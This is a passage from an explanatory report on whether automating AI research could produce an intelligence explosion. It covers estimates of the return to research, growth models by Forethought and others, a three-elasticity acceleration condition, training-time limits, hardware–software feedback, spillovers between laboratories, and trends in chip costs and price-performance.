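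Eth and Davidson express this balance with the return to research, r, the number of doublings of software that one doubling of cumulative research buys. Each new doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time it takes is therefore the previous time multiplied by

2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than 1 when r is above 1. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times the research and 0.71 times the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the research and twice the time. Starting from a doubling time of 30 days, the two cases run as follows:

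| Doubling | Days taken, r = 2 | Total days | Days taken, r = 0.5 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 21 | 51 | 60 | 90 |
| 3rd | 15 | 66 | 120 | 210 |
| 4th | 11 | 77 | 240 | 450 |
| 5th | 7.5 | 84 | 480 | 930 |
| 6th | 5.3 | 90 | 960 | 1,890 |

With r at 2, the total time never passes 102 days, however many doublings there are. With r at 0.5, six doublings take more than five years, and growth is exactly linear. Software rises from 1 to 2 in 30 days, from 2 to 4 in 60 and from 4 to 8 in 120, so it gains one unit every 30 days. In this version of the model, feedback strength is E = 2 − 1/r, which is 0 when r is 0.5 and 1.5 when r is 2.

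### Estimates of the return to research

One can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI's median estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated r at 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

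Eth and Davidson put the current value for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. This range is higher than most of the individual estimates because those leave out gains made after a model's main training and abilities that earlier models lacked. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, mainly because researchers had always had a growing supply of chips for experiments. Under the formula above, the lower range covers everything from linear progress to a runaway. They consider an explosion fairly likely but say nobody can be confident either way.

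Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, narrows this down to a median of 1.2 through a chain of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains made after the main training | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
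| No new, larger scale of hardware to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Each step is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on individual judgements. Without the reduction for a fixed scale of hardware, it rises to about 2.1. Without the doubling for more capable models, it falls to about 0.6, which means progress would slow down instead of speeding up. To allow for this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress speeds up after the initial jump, at least for a while.

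### How fast and how far an explosion would go

The return to research determines whether progress speeds up, but the size of the change also depends on how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of AI researchers may not double the pace, since they get in one another's way and share a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden therefore use

dS/dt = a·(L^α·C^(1−α))^λ·S^(1−β)

where S is the level of software, L the research labour that AI supplies, C the fixed computing power for experiments and a a constant. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments, while λ and β measure duplicated effort and rising difficulty, as in Jones's model. Since L grows in proportion to S, the feedback strength is

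E = 1 + αλ − β

and r equals αλ/β. Their median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so E is 1.05, only just above the exponential case. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by about 23%.

This makes the curves in the earlier table much gentler. If r is 2, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last instead of 71%. If r is 0.5, it takes 123% as long instead of 200%. Growth doesn't start off as slowly as linear for any values in their ranges, because the lowest possible E is 0.1. In this model, a weak return to research first produces a fading exponential, and progress becomes linear only later, as software approaches its limits.

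Those limits are the least certain part. Davidson and Houlden guess that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations, compared with 10^28 to train the first AI that could fully automate AI research. Allowing for errors in both figures, they suppose that training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matched human learning. They then add another four to ten factors of ten, for instance because AI could study far more material than anyone can in a lifetime. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. The return to research falls steadily as efficiency approaches the limit. With their median values, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress starts to slow.

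They also estimate the initial jump in the speed of software progress, imagining that 30 AI systems replace each researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model suggest that software would then improve 10 to 28 times as fast as before. To be cautious, they use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, and measured progress in years at the recent overall pace. For scale, three years separate GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separate that model from OpenAI's o3. Half of recent progress came from more computing power, so three years of overall progress from software alone equals six years of software progress. The last column of this table is a separate calculation of the odds if the initial jump were the whole story and the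 pace then stayed constant:

| Progress compressed | Davidson and Houlden's model | Initial jump only |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 years into 1 year | about 60% | about 60% |
| Over 10 years into 1 year | about 20% | about 17% |
| Over 3 years into 4 months | about 40% | about 21% |
| Over 10 years into 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

The self-reinforcing loop matters for short, extreme bursts of progress, but it hardly changes the odds over a full year, because the simulations in which progress speeds up roughly balance those in which it slows down. The best-known result, a 60% chance of three years' progress in one, depends mostly on how much faster research becomes as soon as AI takes it over. That figure would stay almost the same if r were exactly 1, but would fall a great deal if the initial jump were only threefold.

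Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a rough calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They think progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as today, and possibly ten times. They rule out thirty times unless AI research produces a fundamentally new approach.

### Forecasts in which hardware keeps growing

In practice, companies would keep buying chips while AI took over the research. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models this using spending on chips, hardware research and software research as inputs. AI speeds up both kinds of research as it automates more of the work. "Takeoff" means the time from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them. The median estimate is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

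Slower hardware would lengthen such a takeoff without stopping the software half of the loop. The 2.9 years are not comparable with the compression figures above, because they cover the period before full automation, while Davidson and Houlden measure from full automation onward. The interval's upper end is about 16 times its lower end, so the same framework allows for both a sudden transition and one that lasts longer than a decade.

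The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used another method for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to reach superhuman AI without AI's help, and then how much AI would shorten that time. They expected progress to be 5 times as fast with AI that codes as well as the best programmers, and 417 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher. A step that would take people ten years would take two years at the lower speed and nine days at the higher. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that forecast's median.

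The group later published the AI Futures model, which extends the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could take over coding. After that, progress depends on coding labour, experimental compute and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better AI improves both coding and taste, which speeds up the research that produces better AI. The model uses a separate forecast for the stock of chips, and AI does not speed up the stock's growth, so the acceleration has to come from software, as in the Forethought models.

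### How firmly researchers hold the view

The most prominent statement of this position is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. They argue that an intelligence explosion is possible, on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, and that governments should prepare because so much is at stake. They think AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start such an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not independent support for the Forethought models.

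The paper's main evidence on diminishing returns comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval also includes values below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the central values and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. Their calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

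That date relies on the 2.6-fold speed-up per doubling of researchers that Naam pointed out, which comes from an average λ of 1.40, above the maximum of 1 in Jones's model. With λ at 0.6, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. Software would also have to double 20 times instead of eight or nine, a millionfold improvement. But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers, which could bring a tenfold speed-up much sooner.

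For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen of the interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two people clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement. Some people must therefore have both ranked the risk highly and doubted explosive growth, which is consistent because a person can worry about something they think is unlikely.

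Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand that earlier objections were wrong. More sceptical participants replied that companies want to impress investors. In 15 interviews, people also distinguished between running experiments and coming up with good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. If they are right, AI could take over most of the hours of work in a research project, and the project's pace could still depend on people.

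We cannot infer the views of the whole profession from these interviews. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before AI systems wrote most of the code at leading companies, so opinions may have changed.

### The time needed to train each generation

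Even if research became almost instant, a developer would still have to train the next model, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. If every gain had to wait for a new training run, AI could improve itself only about four times a year, however many AI researchers were at work.

Eth and Davidson point out that developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model with brief additional training or better tools, or by using part of each efficiency gain to save time. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of 10 to train a more capable model and the remaining factor of 3 to shorten the run from two months to about three weeks. Training runs last for months today partly because developers choose that length, and they would choose shorter runs if a model went out of date within weeks.

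Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model by having training time halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. In a typical accelerating case, the pace doubles after every five doublings of software. With retraining it takes six, because one doubling is used to shorten training. The probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. But this version sets no lower limit on the length of a training run, so it tests how much the need to shorten runs slows the acceleration, not what happens when they can't get any shorter.

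A lower limit on the length of each round of improvement would rule out a literal infinity, because infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if they shorten fast enough. The proof in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has only one other condition, that the gains add up without limit. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) meets both conditions because each round takes half as long as the last, as it does for Yudkowsky's researchers on chips.

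Technology can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Suppose the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. The total length of these rounds grows without limit. After a year there have been about 91,000 rounds, the latest of which took half a minute, and the technology is still at a finite level, however large the gain in each round. If the lengths shrink only slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01 for the nth round, infinitely many rounds fit into about 100 months. The technology can then become infinite even if the gains shrink from one round to the next.

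Training runs and physical experiments will always take some time. Some self-improvement loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program that manages its own work, but those improvements probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. These limits rule out infinite growth, which few researchers expect anyway, but they are a much weaker objection to more modest forecasts. At the recent rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. Achieving that in one year would require a 5.6-fold gain per generation with four training runs, or a 1.8-fold gain with monthly runs.

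Growth can also stay faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests a likely sequence. Progress is exponential at the speed of human research, then its growth rate climbs as AI shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and it levels off when the improvements run out. In the middle phase, if a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and so on up to 120% in the twelfth, it would multiply about 310-fold in a year. If the pattern continued, the growth rate would rise every month, but the measure would still be finite at every date.

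## The case that the outcome turns on a few measurable numbers

Economists who model self-improving AI mostly take neither side. In their equations, the same feedback loop can fade, hold steady or run away, depending on numbers that have to be measured. Cunningham and colleagues think Good went too far in 1965 when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. In their view, the explosion may not come if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, or if the loop has to wait for something AI can't provide. Chollet's conclusion, the opposite of Good's, depends on the same unmeasured numbers.

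### From growth theory to AI research

In Jones's 1995 model, people do all the research, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that models of this family generally predict explosive growth once an economy can expand its labour force by reinvesting output, as it already does with machines. AI that could flexibly replace workers would make this possible. A richer economy would run more AI workers, who would produce more output and more ideas, making it richer still. The paper treats this argument as fairly strong because the same models account reasonably well for both recent steady growth and growth in the distant past.

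Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in 2017 why partial automation might not be enough to accelerate growth. Their model divides production into many tasks that machines can take over. Growth can accelerate in this model, and even explode, but the tasks that still need people can limit it. As automated work gets cheaper, those tasks make up a growing share of total cost, which economists call a Baumol effect.

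### A loop with three links

Cunningham and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies and arrived at a condition that a company could check against its own records. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates on a fixed supply of staff and chips if

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, u is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). "Research effort" combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity.

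To see how the condition works, suppose algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold and c is 6.5. The next models score 6.5 points higher, which adds 6.5 × u to the logarithm of research effort. With a return to research of r, that extra effort produces a further gain in algorithmic efficiency of r × 6.5 × u. If that number is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

In the notation of Jones's model, the feedback strength is

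E = 1 − β + λ·u·c

and since r equals λ/β, E passes 1 exactly when the product of the three elasticities does. The Forethought models, in which AI does all the research and the AI workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, are the special case where u × c equals 1. That leaves r to decide the matter alone.

Researchers can estimate r from historical data without measuring λ and β separately. In Jones's model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort. If that rate has been steady, R^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this comparison as the conventional test for an explosion.

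### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into the condition. An estimate from 2024 has algorithmic efficiency tripling every year. Research effort also grew about threefold a year, since staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. The return to research is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They set c at 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute. They have almost no evidence on u, so they ask how large it would have to be:

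u > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each ECI point must therefore raise research output by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

For comparison, they estimate what a point has been worth since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and in 2026 Anthropic's own engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The gain per point is then

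ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%, which is below the threshold. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive over those 16 points.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still add a lot to algorithmic progress. With u at 0.087, the product of the three elasticities is 0.56, so each gain leads to another about 56% as large. The original gain and all those that follow add up to 2.3 times the original, compared with at most 1.25 times on Naam's estimate. Growth in staff and chips would then produce more than twice as much algorithmic progress as it would without AI's help.

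Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, although they discuss the reasons only briefly. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because labour is only part of what research requires. If AI had only doubled research output over the 16 points, output would have risen by about 4% per point.

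But they also think u is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the value of a point climbed steadily from zero and the total gain was fourfold, the latest point would be worth about 17%, which is over the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would be worth about 9%. The calibration is therefore better evidence about the past two years as a whole than about the newest models.

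### How easily the answer changes

The assumed return of 1 depends on algorithms improving threefold a year. If they improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess when all kinds of training count, the return would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold would fall to about 7%, below the same 9%. This table gives the product of the three elasticities for each combination, and acceleration requires a value above 1:

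| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | AI doubled research output over the 16 points | AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two optimistic figures produces acceleration, and they may be inconsistent with the third number, c. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms also improved tenfold a year, a slope of 6.5 would imply gains of about 25 ECI points a year, but the best models have gained about 15. A threefold improvement would imply 17, which is much closer. Keeping the tenfold rate therefore means lowering the slope to about 3.9, which raises the threshold to 12%, above 9% again. This check is rough because good figures on training compute have been scarce since 2024, but it shows that changing one number at a time can be misleading.

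The return could also be lower than 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside the company knows how much of its research spending goes to that work. If the work were 10% of spending and grew 100-fold in a year, while everything else tripled, research effort would have grown about 4.3-fold. If algorithms had still only tripled in efficiency, the return would be about 0.76 and the threshold about 20%.

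### Bursts that run out

A loop that passes the test may later stop passing it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even cutting that step's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

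A METR experiment from July 2026 suggests that AI agents run out of easy gains quickly. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Their first improvements were cheap, but progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimated that people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run on a task that many people had already worked on, so they are weak evidence about new problems. Still, they are a reason not to assume that u stays the same as companies spend more on AI research.

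### When hardware and software improve each other

The analysis so far has held the supply of chips fixed. In practice, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can speed up software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) includes this feedback by modeling the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

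Growth in a single technology accelerates if E is above 1. For several technologies, the effects form a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one technology's yearly gain rises when its own level, or another technology's, rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures how strongly all the effects together reinforce growth, is above 1.

Take an invented example with two technologies:

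| Effect on the yearly gain in | of 1% better software | of 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Hardware | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The eigenvalue is the multiple by which both yearly gains respond when software and hardware grow in the right proportion. Here, that means hardware grows 0.82% for every 1% of growth in software. The yearly gain in software then rises by 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.82, or 0.81%. The yearly gain in hardware rises by 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.82, or 0.66%, which is 0.81 times hardware's own growth of 0.82%. Because the eigenvalue is about 0.8, yearly gains rise more slowly than the technologies themselves, and percentage growth falls toward zero.

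Now raise both cross-effects from 0.5 to 0.8 and leave the rest alone. For equal cross-effects x, the eigenvalue in this example is

0.3 + √(0.01 + x²)

which comes to about 1.1, so growth accelerates. Neither technology comes close to sustaining itself, with self-effects of only 0.4 and 0.2, but together they do. A quicker check is to multiply how far each technology falls short of 1 on its own, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and compare this with the product of the cross-effects. With 0.5 the product is 0.25, which is too little, and with 0.8 it is 0.64, which is enough.

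In the same example, suppose chips become so much harder to improve that hardware's self-effect drops from 0.2 to −0.2, while the cross-effects stay at 0.8. The eigenvalue falls from 1.1 to about 0.95, and progress no longer accelerates. If better software didn't help chip design, the eigenvalue would be 0.4, no matter how strongly chips affected software. So in this framework, hardware becoming harder to improve can prevent acceleration, but only if the other effects are too weak to make up for it.

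The economy adds another loop, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips and research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an automated economy grows explosively if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar in output. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that AI companies already use extra revenue to buy more chips. But adding these loops to their condition requires five more elasticities, and they found little direct evidence on how much economic output rises as AI becomes more capable.

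In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They also found that this result holds despite bottlenecks as long as automation advances fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six-year figure is a forecast only for someone who already expects full automation. It is compatible with the 9% estimate, from another paper Basil Halperin worked on, because that estimate describes companies where people still do much of the work.

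Having several feedback loops also makes it more likely that at least one is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that each loop could do this by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are rough judgements, not measurements. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, so an acceleration that relies mainly on chip production could take a long time to show.

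### Why more AI workers may not be enough

In Jones's model, enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli rejects this in a GovAI paper, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Many copies of a weak AI may likewise be unable to replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

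Research output R then has two ceilings. If L is the number of human researchers, X the AI workforce in human equivalents, and α the share of tasks that AI can do,

R ≤ L + X and R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6. If AI can do half of the tasks, research output can never exceed about six times what people would produce alone, even with unlimited chips, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do almost everything but the chips support only as many AI workers as there are people, output can at most double. An explosion needs both ceilings to rise fast enough. More precisely, each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double the AI workforce and also more than double the ceiling that comes from human-only tasks.

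Efficiency only just meets this requirement. Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI's efficiency at fixed tasks grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07. If experimental compute also counts as a research input, inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year and the return is 0.8, which is too low to meet the requirement.

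Nobody outside the companies has a full list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories but published only totals. Tadepalli instead estimates capability from METR's time horizon. Judging by how human working hours divide between short and long tasks in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. This yields a return of 3.45, well above 1. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and Tadepalli's lowest value for the distribution of task lengths would cut the return to about 1.4, still above 1.

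Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, with each input drawn at random from a range based on published estimates:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while the other five inputs together account for 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Capability matters less because it usually exceeds the required threshold by a wide margin, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

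Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends partly on how much weight a single study gets, because the central efficiency rate is an average of four estimates. One of them counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and it is about a tenth of the others. Leaving it out would raise the return on efficiency from 1.07 to about 1.26. The model also omits experimental compute as a bottleneck, which makes an explosion look more likely. Two other simplifications make it look less likely. The model assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks, and it does not separately represent an AI with better research judgement than any person.

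The result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak at present. They ask whether the latest capability gains speed up research enough to sustain acceleration now. Tadepalli asks where growth would end up if recent rates of improvement continued indefinitely. The loop could be too weak to sustain acceleration in 2026 and become strong enough later if those rates continued, because AI would take over tasks that people still do.

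### Improvements that spread between laboratories

These calibrations treat AI research as one organisation, but companies hire from one another, read one another's papers and sometimes use the same tools. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what difference this makes. His model borrows from epidemiology the idea of a reproduction number, which for a disease is the number of people that each patient infects. For AI research it is

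R = χ·a / σ

where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity and χ is the fraction of that potential that survives testing, training and deployment. The symbol σ here means how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements reproduce themselves if R is above 1 and die out if it is below. This is close to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, as Burtsev notes.

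When there are several laboratories, each has its own reproduction number and also gains from the others' discoveries. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 and pick up 0.25 from each of the others. None could sustain an acceleration alone, but an improvement that reaches all three leads to a further improvement in each that is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1, times as large. The group is therefore over the threshold. As in the example of software and hardware, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers exceeds 1.

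Burtsev compares three hypothetical networks. In the first, the laboratories keep most improvements to themselves. In the second, they share a great deal but put in 20% less effort than in the first. In the third, rival national blocs put in 20% more effort than in the first but are slow to adopt one another's advances. The results depend on where Burtsev sets the thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tests.

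| Network | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open sharing | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The sharing network has the shortest second step even though its members put in the least effort. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate mechanisms, not to match data, so the years are not forecasts. Whatever the exact years, the loop is hard to judge from one company's figures, because a company might find its own loop too weak and still belong to an industry that is accelerating. The size of this sharing effect is hard to estimate because algorithms improved partly through companies copying one another, so the historical return to research already includes some of it.

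Burtsev's model also quantifies how the generation time limits the speed of growth, a limit the philosopher Toby Ord stresses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If each improvement leads to one 1.2 times as large six months later, the effect grows at most 1.44-fold a year, however many chips a company has. Cunningham and colleagues' condition omits this delay, which is one reason it can show whether growth speeds up but not when anyone would notice.

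### What companies would have to measure

Most of the missing numbers are in the accounts of a few companies. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside those companies, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI workers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

Data on how companies divide their research budgets would help show whether progress will accelerate. If a company spends its budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. Older estimates suggest that one extra ECI point raises research effort as much as having 15 to 30% more AI workers would. If AI workers take up half of the budget, a point adds 7.5 to 15% to research effort. With a threshold of 15%, acceleration would require AI workers to take up just over half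 of the budget at the upper estimate. At the lower estimate, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. The estimates of 15 to 30% rest on a 2023 study of much weaker models, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of spending, though a company that knew its own share could easily do this calculation.

Experiments would be better evidence than accounts. A company could give randomly chosen teams more AI labour or more computing power and compare their results, although this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would change little, chips are the bottleneck, and millions of AI researchers would also change little. Companies would have to repeat the exercise with each new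 model, since the elasticities change as AI improves. By Burtsev's analysis, a loop that has only just passed the threshold at first looks like ordinary fast progress, so benchmark scores alone would not reveal it.

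## How fast computing power grows, and what limits it

People who say that hardware is slowing down may mean any of several trends, which no longer move together. Engineers now take longer to double the number of transistors in a given area, and the newest transistors may cost more than the ones they replace. Yet a dollar still buys more computation every year, and the world's supply of AI chips is growing even faster. In the table below, the transistor figures come from estimates compiled by the website Live in the Future. The others come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

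| Measure | Earlier or longer trend | Latest trend |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | +30% a year (2004–2020) | +16% a year (2020–2025) |
| Cost per transistor | −13% a year (2004–2022) | disputed; up to 22% higher in the newest process |
| Price-performance of AI chips | +32% a year (since the early 2010s) | +49% a year (2023–2025) |
| Energy efficiency of AI chips | – | +29% to +40% a year |
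| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | about 6-fold a year (2023) | 2.5-fold a year (since 2024) |
| Training compute of leading language models | – | 5-fold a year (since 2020) |

### Smaller transistors on more expensive wafers

A chip factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and it charges by the wafer. If a new process packs transistors twice as densely and the wafer price stays the same, each transistor costs half as much. That saving has shrunk because density is rising more slowly and wafer prices have climbed. Live in the Future estimates that a billion transistors cost $11.30 in 2004, $2.77 in 2011 and $0.97 in 2022. The figures leave out defective chips and draw on press reports and consultants' estimates, so the direction is more reliable than the exact amounts.

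Nobody outside the industry knows for certain whether the latest manufacturing process has reversed the decline in cost per transistor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, introduced its "2-nanometre" process in 2025, with about 23% more transistors per unit of area than the one before. If the older wafers cost $20,000, a new one could cost about $24,600 without raising the cost per transistor. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* put the price above $30,000, which would make each transistor about 22% more expensive. PhoneArena reported $22,000 to $24,000, which would make it 2 to 10% cheaper. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that the cost per transistor has started to rise, after several generations in which it barely fell. Wafers made with the next process may cost up to $45,000, according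 to HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*.

Part of the cause is physical. When the parts of a transistor are only a few atoms thick, current leaks through barriers that should stop it, so manufacturers have to redesign the transistor as well as shrink it. In TSMC's new process, the part that switches the current wraps all the way around thin sheets of silicon. Printing such small features requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

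Politics also makes chips more expensive. TSMC is building factories outside Taiwan, including in Arizona, where it is investing $165 billion. Fudzilla reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips made there cost 5 to 20% more than chips from Taiwan. The extra cost is due to the factories' location and would exist even if transistors were still easy to shrink.

### Why a dollar still buys more computation

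Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. A dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Three years that include one such switch are a short period for estimating a trend, and the longer record suggests a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year.

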